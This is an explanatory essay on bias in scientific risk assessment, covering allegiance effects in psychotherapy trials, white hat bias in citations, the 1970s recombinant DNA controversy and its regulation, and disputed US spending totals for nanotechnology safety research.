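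Researchers have measured loyalty on a larger scale in trials of psychotherapy, where people who developed a treatment often help to test it. Therapists know which therapy they are giving, so these trials can't hide the treatment as drug trials do. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covered 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of several trials. The researchers looked for signs of allegiance, such as a trial author who had developed the therapy or trained the therapists.

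In each meta-analysis, Dragioti and colleagues divided the odds ratio from the trials with an allegiant author by the odds ratio from the others. The average result was 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). If the other trials found that a therapy doubled the odds of recovery, trials with an allegiant author would typically find that it multiplied them by 2.6. The ratio was 2.39 where someone had both developed the therapy and supervised or trained the therapists. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied kind, it was only 1.07, which chance could explain. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the trials without an allegiant author had better results.

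Some researchers object that the allegiance effect isn't bias, because people who developed a therapy may deliver it better. Allegiance made a clear difference only in trials that did not check whether therapists followed the intended method (a ratio of 1.54, against 0.99 in trials that did). This fits both explanations, since checks could stop enthusiasts from giving extra attention to patients receiving their favoured therapy, but could also bring other therapists up to the developer's standard. The confidence intervals for the two ratios overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain.

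Loyalty can also affect what a treatment is compared with, as company money does in drug trials. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025) covers trials that compared humanistic therapy, which includes non-directive counselling, with other kinds. Many of the researchers favoured the other kinds, and many trials gave the humanistic group less than a full treatment. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to believe in their own ideas rather than to an intention to deceive. It suggests having each therapy's supporters plan and supervise their own part of a trial.

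### Good causes and generous citations

Scientists can favour a good cause when they describe other people's results. Cope and Allison named this white hat bias, after the heroes of old Westerns, and measured it in citations of two studies of sugary drinks and obesity. Each study had some statistically significant results and some that were not, so later writers could choose which to report. FoodNavigator's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009) reports that 165 papers in the sample cited one study and 41 cited the other. According to the passages quoted by Lusk in *Do Scientists Mislead?*, 84.3% of the papers rated for the first study and 66.7% for the second exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on the drinks helps. Only four papers played it down, whereas careless errors should have gone in both directions.

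Cope and Allison declared grants and fees from food and drink companies, among many other sources, and Cope had just taken a job with a maker of soy ingredients. Allison said no industry contact had prompted the research.

A deeper problem is that the result that supported the good cause was also the more striking one. Scientists may cite findings of an effect more readily than findings of no effect, whatever the subject. The other example, breastfeeding as a protection against obesity, has the same weakness. To separate zeal from a general preference for positive results, someone would have to examine citations on a subject where a finding of no effect supports the good cause.

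Public health researchers have also disputed the charge of white hat bias. According to the 2023 guidance *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, the charge is considerably overstated, industries have often portrayed expertise as a bias, and financial conflicts do more harm. The guidance cites a 2018 review of articles on sugary drinks, in which 93% of those with industry ties reached a weak or null conclusion about harm, compared with 18% of independent articles. This gap is far larger than any researchers have found from commitment to good causes, but it concerns the conclusions of studies, while Cope and Allison examined how later papers described studies. Sugary drinks could well be harmful, as most of the independent studies found, even if scientists overstated what two particular studies had shown.

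### Schneider's double ethical bind

The press rewards strong claims, no matter who funds the researcher. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this pressure from experience. In the summer of 1988, heat and drought in the United States put the greenhouse effect on magazine covers and television news, though one year's weather could not establish a trend. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, an editorial for fellow specialists, Schneider (1988) welcomed the attention but feared that a cold summer the next year would reduce scientists' credibility.

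Schneider described scientists who want to prevent harm as caught in a "double ethical bind". Loyalty to the scientific method requires them to state every caveat, but they also have to reach the public through the media, and a twenty-second television spot that might reach 50 million people is too short for caveats. Schneider's own solution was to say that the greenhouse effect loads the climate's dice. Hot summers come up more often, but no single hot summer proves that the dice are loaded.

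The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this conflict to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said scientists must tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. That takes public support and therefore media coverage, so they have to offer "scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements, and make little mention of any doubts". He said no formula could resolve this conflict and each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

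Critics usually quote Schneider's remark about scary scenarios and leave out its ending. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, and attributed to him a sentence he had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider (1996) replied that he had been objecting to soundbite journalism. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books that include the caveats.

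The full quotation shows that Schneider was not recommending exaggeration. It doesn't resolve the tension, though, and in 1988 he had described the choice as one of "uneasy trade-offs among worthy but conflicting values". His candour harmed him, since opponents were still using the quotation against him decades later. That is a reason to believe that the pressure is real, though it doesn't show that climate scientists gave in to it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists have tended to understate the danger instead, perhaps partly because they feared attacks like those on Schneider.

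### When the warning is right

Groups with a mission have sometimes been right well before officials. Scientists founded the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967 to stop the spraying of the insecticide DDT, five years before the EPA banned most uses of it. In 1998 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, published *Liquid Candy*, a warning about sugary drinks, when most experts blamed dietary fat for weight gain. In 2015 the committee that advises the US government on diet judged that there was strong evidence linking these drinks to obesity.

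However, people tend to remember the warnings that came true. The institute in the earlier example of 1,000 hazards could point to an impressive list of 90 correct warnings, but it also issued 540 false ones.

Even so, such an institute can correct for an opposite bias. The table below pairs it with the company from the same example that alarm would harm, and assumes that the two reach their judgements separately.

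| Who raises the alarm | Serious hazards | Harmless hazards | Chance the hazard is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27 | 27 | 50% |
| Institute only | 63 | 513 | 11% |
| Company only | 3 | 18 | 14% |
| Neither | 7 | 342 | 2% |

When the company and the institute both raise the alarm, an outsider has as much reason to worry as if a neutral tester had raised it. When the institute warns and the company denies, the outsider's estimate of the chance of a serious hazard returns almost to the initial 10%. The institute helps most when it stays quiet, because the company's silence alone leaves that chance at 8%, but if the institute has also looked and raised no alarm, it falls to 2%. This benefit depends on the institute staying quiet about hazards that aren't serious, which its donors have little reason to reward.

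### How little research there is

Cochrane's review of industry funding drew on thousands of trials, while the evidence on loyalty and good causes consists of one strong experiment with 108 experts, some weaker ones, an average effect in psychotherapy that researchers interpret differently, and citation counts. None of it compares the findings of risk-focused institutes with those of other bodies on the same hazards. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* (2025) argues that researchers ignore bias when no company is involved.

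Researchers' grants are easier to identify than their convictions. In *Understanding the public voices and researchers speaking into the 5G narrative*, de Vocht and Albers (2024) defended their earlier study of claims about the health effects of 5G phone networks. Critics had accused them of labelling independent scientists as activists, and they had to explain how they had sorted articles by their authors' links to industry or to campaigns.

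Campaigning institutes can be biased, as industry can, but it would be a mistake to treat them as no better than tobacco companies. Researchers have measured the tobacco industry's influence and found it very large, whereas the size of an institute's bias is usually unknown. One quick check for bias is whether the institute has ever published a finding that a hazard it investigated was minor.

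## Scientists assessing the hazards of their own field: recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments, including ones they wanted to do themselves. By early 1978 at least two of the eleven were ready to call their warning exaggerated. They kept their letters and drafts, and the government published much of its own record, so historians can follow how the claims changed and what else was happening at the time.

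The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Restriction enzymes cut DNA at particular points, and some leave "sticky" ends that attach to any other piece cut the same way. Researchers can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene as it multiplies. Researchers usually chose *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and mostly its K-12 strain, which laboratories had grown since the 1920s.

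### A warning from inside the field

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in people. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed putting the hybrid into the bacterium, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson wrote as an insider, having directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of the controversy.

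Other scientists were less patient. That August Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, gave a talk on hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous. He wanted anyone who received them to first acknowledge the possible hazards and take precautions. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now ran Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis there were several ways to force him to share the viruses. Lewis sent the samples a month later.

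At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, disclosed that he and a colleague had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The group also asked the director of the NIH to appoint a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

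The signers' call for a pause went partly against their own interests. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had collaborated on the plasmid work, both signed, and the pause delayed the signers' research along with everyone else's. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg had proposed making recombinant DNA in a grant application as early as 1970. But the sacrifice was modest. The pause lasted about seven months, and the signers wanted the permanent rules to come from the agency that already funded much of their field.

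In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the paused research. Berg chose around 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the end. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told the participants that if they could not agree there was nobody else to turn to. The panel on animal viruses had not realised it had to bring a finished report and began to write one the night before. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, to replace the pause with containment rules that grew stricter with the presumed danger. In their summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers predicted that the techniques would have significant practical uses, though they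 had none yet.

### One agency pays for the research and writes its rules

The NIH was a promoting agency in this case. It was the main funder of recombinant DNA research and had paid most of the cost of the Asilomar conference. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met straight after the conference, and Fredrickson issued the resulting guidelines in June 1976.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two kinds of containment that the guidelines set for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. Biological containment relied on weak bacteria. EK1 meant standard K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required K-12 altered so that only about one bacterium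 in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The NIH could withdraw funds from anyone who broke the rules. Berg estimated in early 1977 that the guidelines covered more than 90% of the work in the United States, but they did not bind companies that took no government money.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency that both funded most of this research and regulated it would have an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Time's *Doomsday* reported another complaint, that David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who was inserting unidentified fragments of fruit fly DNA into bacteria, had led the subcommittee that drafted the guidelines. Critics feared that such fragments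 might give the bacteria dangerous new traits.

The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Stanford's biochemists had $1,439,676 in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects. It also quoted Wallace Rowe, a virologist on the advisory committee, on what the technique meant for young geneticists: "You're dead if you don't do it." In Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, a radical science group argued that when a discovery is close, publications and appointments give some scientists a different balance of risks and benefits from that of most working people. These accounts show that many members of the field had a stake in how its hazards were assessed, though not that anyone misjudged them.

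LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, defended the NIH's dual role as funder and overseer in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson. He accepted that separating the two roles had theoretical advantages, but thought that combining them had worked reasonably well because researchers who depended on NIH money had a strong reason to obey. Walters had served three terms on the committee, so he was not a neutral judge either. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation, and the NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years. The case shows that the agency would punish a researcher who broke its rules, but not whether it would keep rules that most of its researchers had come to resent.

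### The signers revise their warning

Congress considered at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979 and passed none of them. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account. A House bill, *H. R. 7897* (1977), would have regulated the work by amending the Public Health Service Act. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, a report from the same year, described how scientists who had been among the first to warn about the research worked intensively to head off the strictest provisions.

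Their first argument was that the guidelines were enough. In January 1977 Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, assured a congressman that the guidelines gave confidence that dangerous organisms would not escape, so public safety did not require a federal law (Singer, 1977). In February Berg wrote to Fredrickson that the federal and state bills were potentially more hazardous to the nation than the experiments, though he did want some way to make companies follow the guidelines.

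The most important reassurance about the hazard itself came in June 1977, when the NIH brought together infectious disease specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that adding a piece of foreign DNA to E. coli K-12 would not turn it into an epidemic germ. They knew how bacteria cause disease, which many molecular biologists did not, and fewer of them needed the technique for their own careers. Their agreement therefore deserves more weight than the gene splicers' opinion, though it applied only to K-12.

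That September Berg began to draft a public letter for the signers of the 1974 letter. In a first version, *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)* (1977), he called their original concern premature and probably unwarranted, but admitted that more experiments were needed on how long a wider variety of altered organisms could survive. In a later, firmer version, *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation*, he left out that admission and wrote that the signers' earlier apprehensions were "exaggerated and unwarranted" and that a law was "undesirable and unnecessary".

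The later draft is undated, but Berg must have written it by the middle of February 1978. On 14 February, Daniel Nathans, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University and another of the eleven, wrote to Berg to agree with "the proposed letter" and query some phrases (Nathans, 1978). He doubted that recombinant DNA had radically altered views of how genes work in disease, and wanted to drop a reference to public anxiety. Both phrases are in the draft.

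The archived copy is unsigned, and the catalogue names Berg as author and Nathans as editor. Berg wrote "we" throughout, and Hogness and Cohen had contributed ideas to the September version, but the draft is evidence only of what Berg and Nathans were prepared to say, not of what the other nine were.

On 17 October 1977, between the dates of the two drafts, a signer of the 1974 letter wrote to Congress in the first person about the House bill. The tone of the 1977 letter also falls between those of the drafts.

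| Date | Text | On the hazard | On legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Letter by Berg and colleagues | Potentially serious; defer some experiments until someone has evaluated it | Not discussed; asks the NIH for guidelines |
| September 1977 | Draft by Berg | Concern "premature, and probably, unwarranted" | Rush to legislate unwarranted |
| 17 October 1977 | Letter from one signer | Concern "not supported by presently available evidence" | House bill unwarranted and unwise |
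| By February 1978 | Draft by Berg, edited by Nathans | Fears "exaggerated and unwarranted" | Undesirable and unnecessary |
| January 1979 | Berg to a US senator | "never more than conjectural", now "highly improbable" | Opposed at every level of government |

The October letter is the most careful of the later texts. Saying that current evidence does not support a concern leaves room for new evidence, whereas calling the concern exaggerated implies that it was a mistake from the start. The 1974 letter had not estimated any risk. Its signers had said that nobody knew the risk and that somebody should find out, and a reassuring answer does not make that request an exaggeration. Berg (1979) gave this better account in the last text in the table, a letter to Senator Harrison Schmitt, explaining that the signers had not been convinced of imminent danger but had wanted a careful examination before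 anyone went "full-speed ahead".

The evidence improved between 1974 and early 1978, but by less than the change in wording suggests. Berg's later draft reported more than 250 investigations with no indication of harm. If each had carried a 1.2% chance of harming someone, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 250 (0.988 to the power of 250 is 0.05). The count ruled out frequent accidents but not one accident in every thousand investigations, which would matter a great deal if an accident could start an epidemic. Most of the 250 had taken place under precautions, and harm that nobody was looking for would have gone unnoticed.

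Berg also reported that altered bacteria did not outcompete their parent strains "in the absence of a selection" for them. The qualification matters because antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and the signers had asked colleagues not to create new kinds of resistance.

The timing of the letter was political. When Berg (1977) sent Nathans the September drafts, he explained that Kennedy was withdrawing his bill, and hoped that the signers could persuade an Academy committee to come out against legislation. If they did, he thought, the matter might die and "our public statement would be unnecessary". But a correction to a mistaken risk estimate would have been useful to the public whether or not Congress acted. Berg had also already rejected the bills in February 1977, four months before Falmouth. He continued to oppose them as his main reason changed from the strength of the guidelines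 to the smallness of the danger.

None of this shows that Berg was insincere. People often look harder for evidence when they need it, and the evidence they find may be good. Berg still held the view in 1979, and he blamed sensational journalists, politicians and single-issue groups for the public's fears. He had some grounds for this, since in his 1977 letter to Fredrickson he had quoted an opponent who thought that the spread of experimental cancer "may be confidently expected".

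### The polyoma experiments

The best-known direct test of the hazard was an NIH experiment led by Malcolm Martin and Rowe, the committee member quoted in the Harvard Crimson. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn hamsters. Polyoma does not make people ill, so the team could look for infections in animals with little danger to staff.

Martin, Rowe and their colleagues cut polyoma's ring of DNA and joined it either to a plasmid or to the DNA of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew the products in disabled K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. They injected other mice with the purified DNA or with lambda particles that carried it. They then tested the mice's blood for the antibodies that a polyoma infection would produce, and compared the results with those of the ordinary virus.

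Mouse experiments published in 1979 suggested that polyoma DNA was much safer to handle in K-12 bacteria than in the virus it came from. No mouse that swallowed the bacteria became infected, and some of the constructs were at least ten million times less infectious than the virus.

The hamster results were less comforting. Suckling hamsters develop tumours when polyoma genes get into their cells, even if the virus does not multiply. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979), from the same laboratory, reported that viral DNA cut in the region coding for a protein called large T caused markedly more tumours in injected hamsters than intact DNA did. The virus needs large T to copy itself, so such a cut can make its DNA both less infectious and more likely to cause cancer. Splicing a virus into a plasmid requires a cut somewhere, so infection in mice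 was a poor guide to the risk of tumours.

Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the polyoma work had not settled the question of risk and that some of its results suggested danger. Some of the recombinant material had caused infections or tumours when injected, which showed that DNA grown in a bacterium could still be active in an animal. Defenders of the experiments replied that the recombinant material should be compared with the virus itself. Researchers could already work with polyoma, they argued, and a version ten million times less infectious could hardly be a new threat to them.

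Each side was right about a different question. The comparison with the virus shows that cloning polyoma was safer than growing it. But no experiment with an already dangerous virus could test whether a gene that is harmless where it naturally occurs might do harm inside a gut bacterium.

### The rules relax

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, before the polyoma papers appeared. The revisions, in force from January 1979, eased containment for work with *E. coli* and left much of the interpretation and enforcement to researchers' own institutions. By then Singer, who had sent out the first warning letter in 1973, thought the committee was relaxing the rules too slowly.

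In September 1979 the committee voted to exempt most K-12 experiments from the guidelines. On 29 December a Harvard microbiologist on the committee wrote to Fredrickson, asking him to reconsider. He had reread the NIH-sponsored risk studies, and in one of them the disabled bacteria had survived in human volunteers at higher levels than predicted. The tests of whether such bacteria could pass their genes to others had left out the oxygen-avoiding species that make up most of the gut's bacteria. An NIH conference that August had suggested that the best test would use ordinary, undisabled *E. coli*, but nobody had done it. He thought the committee was under so much pressure that it accepted hearsay as fact.

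The exemption went ahead. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar supported proposals to abolish the committee and make the remaining guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the committee and the mandatory guidelines but relaxed the rules further. By about 1982 little oversight remained, and local institutions did most of it.

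### Did politics choose the tests?

The historian Susan Wright argued that scientists and officials had designed the risk assessment to end the controversy. She drew on public documents and on "less accessible places" in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (published online in 2016), and she told the story at length in her book *Molecular Politics*. Her most striking evidence is the transcript of a meeting where scientists planned the tests, and Grist reproduced some of their remarks. The scientists wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". One thought that testing known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and added that they had to consider both because so much science was at stake.

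In this account, the planners chose weakened bacteria because they expected a reassuring result. If those bacteria did no harm, that would be evidence only about weakened strains, whereas the same result with the most dangerous plausible strain would have been good evidence about every weaker one. Testing weakened strains was reasonable because the guidelines required them for many experiments, but the exemption also covered ordinary K-12. There is also a scientific case against starting with pathogens, since finding that a disease-causing strain caused disease would reveal little about K-12.

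The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the finding about cut DNA in August 1979, and *Science* published the team's hamster tests a month later. Grist, which also wrote that some animals developed tumours, therefore went too far in charging that the disturbing results were suppressed and never appeared in a major journal. The NIH may still have given the reassuring results more publicity.

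Walters and the National Library of Medicine give an opposing account, in which scientists loosened cautious rules as experience showed the dangers to be small. This fits the agency's timetable quite well, because the first relaxation came 18 months after Falmouth and the exemption followed the mouse results. It does not explain why the signers opposed legislation before most of that evidence existed. Other countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time, but this does not settle which account is right, because they had the same studies and also feared losing an industry to one another. Wright considered that fear a main cause of deregulation in Britain.

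The later safety record supports the signers' conclusion. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. This is a much harder test than the polyoma experiments, because after the early 1980s laboratories around the world grew recombinant K-12 with few special precautions and would probably have noticed any common danger.

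The record makes it unlikely that the planners hid a serious hazard from the public, but it does not vindicate the way the scientists reached their conclusion. Wright complained that the tests could not have revealed certain dangers, and a weak test can still give the right answer. As for the original warning, Walters estimated that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most, and thought the delay prudent when nobody could estimate the harm. That judgement seems fair, since the 1974 signers had no reliable odds to offer and did not claim to have any.

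### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check more in the recombinant DNA debate than in most disputes about risk. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met in public, and the agency published the committee's transcripts, along with letters and draft bills. Some of the best evidence against the agency comes from scientists' and officials' own records, which American freedom-of-information laws helped critics obtain. But the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, relied partly on a small circle of advisers known as the "kitchen RAC", whose conversations were harder for outsiders to trace.

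In late 1978, more public members joined the committee at the request of Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH. Fredrickson had doubted that laypeople could follow the science but later supported the change. One of the public members was Sheldon Krimsky, later known for his work on the funding effect. According to the Harvard microbiologist's letter, the committee spent much of a morning in December 1979 on a plan to clone parts of the foot-and-mouth disease virus and send them to the company Genentech. Experts connected with the plan told members that the last American outbreak had been in 1929. Krimsky told them only after the vote that there had been another in 1978, close to the one laboratory in the country that worked with the virus.

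In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted work at the P3 level, as Reason reported, and appointed its own review board of residents who did not work in the field. The board heard scientists on both sides and recommended in early 1977 that the research go ahead, with some safeguards beyond those of the NIH. A permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee then inspected laboratories and reviewed containment for proposed experiments. Berg complained in 1979 that local committees in general understood too little of the experiments they judged and wasted scandalous amounts of time. But the Cambridge board's favourable verdict, unlike the researchers' own assessments, came from people who had nothing to gain from the research.

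Holding meetings in the open did not help when people kept their doubts to themselves. The Harvard Crimson reported that junior faculty risked their careers if they objected to the research of tenured colleagues. Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor of biology at Harvard, withdrew from the argument because she "didn't want to lay my head on this particular block". Commercial secrecy was a newer obstacle to openness. When companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly began to submit their plans voluntarily, the committee had to decide for the first time whether to review them in closed meetings.

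## A promoting agency that counts its own safety research: nanotechnology

In the 1970s the NIH both funded recombinant DNA research and wrote its safety rules. A generation later, the body that promoted nanotechnology in the United States also published the official figure for government spending on research into the technology's dangers. People argued mostly about that figure, because nobody yet knew enough to argue about the size of the risk.

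Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Materials can behave differently at this scale. Copper turns transparent, for example, and gold, which is normally inert, speeds up chemical reactions. Particles this small can also enter cells, and some may cross from the blood into the brain.

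President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal research and make the country more competitive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. The Initiative came to include 25 agencies, and 13 of them allocated about $1.3 billion to nanotechnology research in the 2006 fiscal year. The Initiative sets shared goals, coordinates the agencies' plans and publishes what they spend, but it has no research budget of its own and cannot tell an agency what to study.

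Six of the Initiative's seven spending categories covered developing the technology. The seventh covered its effects on society, and from 2005 agencies reported part of that category separately as environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, meaning work whose "primary purpose is to understand and address potential risks". Managers at each agency decided which projects met this definition. The White House budget office collected the figures, but its analysts looked only at totals, not individual projects.

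### Seven totals for one year

The National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget documents put environmental, health, and safety research at $37.7 million for 2006, or 3% of all federal nanotechnology research. In February 2008, the Initiative's *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* gave a 2006 figure of $68 million, spread over 246 projects at seven agencies.

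The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the smaller figure. For its report *Nanotechnology* (2008), auditors read the abstracts or grant applications of the 119 projects that made up nearly all of it and discussed doubtful cases with the agencies. They concluded that 22 projects, which cost $6.5 million, were not mainly about risk. Many of these used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, and some aimed to improve water filters. The 22 projects accounted for 18% of the money, which GAO's summary rounded up to about a fifth.

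The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies challenged the larger figure. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a Washington research institute, had launched this watchdog with the Pew Charitable Trusts in 2005. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008), the watchdog's chief science adviser, told a House committee that only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant to risk. Those 62 had received about $13 million.

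The watchdog graded each project from its published abstract. "Highly relevant" meant that most of the work was explicitly about the health, environmental or safety implications of nanotechnology. "Substantially relevant" meant research on applications or basic science that also had a clear bearing on risk, such as an instrument suitable for both. Work with some or marginal relevance got lower grades. The watchdog graded its own inventory of federal research the same way, and that inventory contained many projects missing from the Initiative's list.

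| Who counted | What qualified | Total for 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative, strategy | Anything that supported one of five areas of risk research | $68 million |
| Initiative, budget documents | Primary purpose is to understand and address risks | $37.7 million |
| GAO | The same, after auditors removed 22 projects | $30.5 million |
| Watchdog, from the strategy's list | Highly or substantially relevant | $28.9 million |
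| Watchdog, from the strategy's list | Highly relevant | $12.8 million |
| Watchdog, from its own inventory | Highly or substantially relevant | $37.8 million |
| Watchdog, from its own inventory | Highly relevant | $20.4 million |

### Why the totals differ

Most of the gap between the Initiative's two figures comes from a change of definition. The $68 million included work that helps risk research but isn't mainly about risk, such as developing instruments for measuring nanomaterials, or developing medical treatments and checking them for toxicity. There is a case for counting both kinds of work, because nobody can study nanoparticles in lung tissue without a way of detecting them, and a drug developer's toxicity data may be as good as anyone else's.

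But a legislator who read that the government had spent $68 million on EHS research would probably assume that the money paid for research into whether nanomaterials are dangerous. The Initiative gave the figure in its executive summary, where it concluded that the government supported more EHS research than anyone had previously identified, but it didn't explain its wider definition until the sixth page. Even John Marburger, the president's science adviser, used the narrower count in his cover letter, which described a request for $76 million in 2009 as double the spending of 2006. Denison, in *NNI's new strategy*, complained on behalf of the Environmental Defense Fund that the Initiative had buried its disclaimer in the fine print.

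Denison also objected that the Initiative had published no dollar figures for individual projects, although it must have had them to calculate the totals. Its list included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which the watchdog graded as marginally relevant and estimated to cost $28.6 million a year. The Initiative cannot have counted the full amount, because its category of instruments and measurement totaled $26.6 million. Without project figures, outsiders could not tell how much of the laboratory's cost the Initiative had counted as safety research.

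GAO blamed the errors in the smaller figure on missing categories and insufficient guidance. Until 2004, agencies could file projects under "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement". The Initiative then adopted new categories and dropped that one while many of the projects were still running. Managers told GAO that they had put these projects under EHS because no other category fit better. Agencies also had no guidance on how to divide the cost of a project that belonged in two categories.

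This explanation is believable, but the errors were concentrated at the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in every field. It ran 20 of the 22 misfiled projects, and those 20 made up 30% of its EHS spending. The other two, at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), cost $0.1 million. GAO removed nothing from the EPA's or NIH's lists. This pattern does not prove that anyone was padding the total, because an agency with a broad mission has more projects that are hard to classify.

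The Initiative also missed research that belonged in the count. The Food and Drug Administration paid for 15 studies of the health risks of nanomaterials between 2004 and 2007 out of its operating funds, and none appeared in the totals. The watchdog's own inventory included $7.6 million more in highly relevant research than the Initiative's list of 246 projects. Officials trying to inflate the figure would be unlikely to leave out the research that most clearly belonged in it.

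The government probably spent between $20 million and $30 million, or about 2% of nanotechnology research, on finding out whether nanomaterials cause harm. GAO's figure may be a little high, because agencies could argue for including their doubtful projects, and the watchdog's $20.4 million may be a little low, because it excluded medical research that tested for harm as a secondary aim. The budget figure of $37.7 million was too high by a quarter to four fifths, and the $68 million figure measured something other than this spending.

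The totals also obscured how little of the research concerned exposure. Without exposure data, researchers cannot estimate the risk from a known hazard. The strategy listed only five projects on human and environmental exposure, costing $1.1 million. When GAO sorted the 97 genuine risk projects by research need, it assigned none to identifying which groups of people were exposed, measuring the general public's exposure, or studying the health of exposed people.

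### What the audits changed

Marburger's office generally agreed with GAO's findings but played down their importance. It replied that the budget total was "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and that small differences in reporting did not harm research planning. GAO's audit gave this argument some support, since it found that the agencies had a reasonable way of setting priorities and coordinated well. The office promised to discuss the reporting guidance at future meetings.

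GAO returned to the subject four years later in *Nanotechnology* (2012), which examined the projects that seven agencies had reported as EHS research in fiscal year 2010.

| | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects reported to GAO | 119 | 236 |
| Money reported to GAO | $37.0 million | $91.4 million |
| Projects not clearly about risk | 22 (18%) | 43 (18%) |
| Money for those projects | $6.5 million (18%) | $15.5 million (17%) |
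| National Science Foundation projects not clearly about risk | 20 of 66 | 20 of 49 |
| Money left after removing doubtful projects | $30.5 million | $76.0 million |

The comparison is rough because GAO reviewed five agencies the first time and seven the second, and the official definition had changed slightly. Still, the overcount was about the same share of the total in both years. By February 2012 the White House had issued no new guidance. National Science Foundation officials told GAO that they reported any project with some relevance to environmental, health and safety issues, although the definition covered only research primarily directed at those issues.

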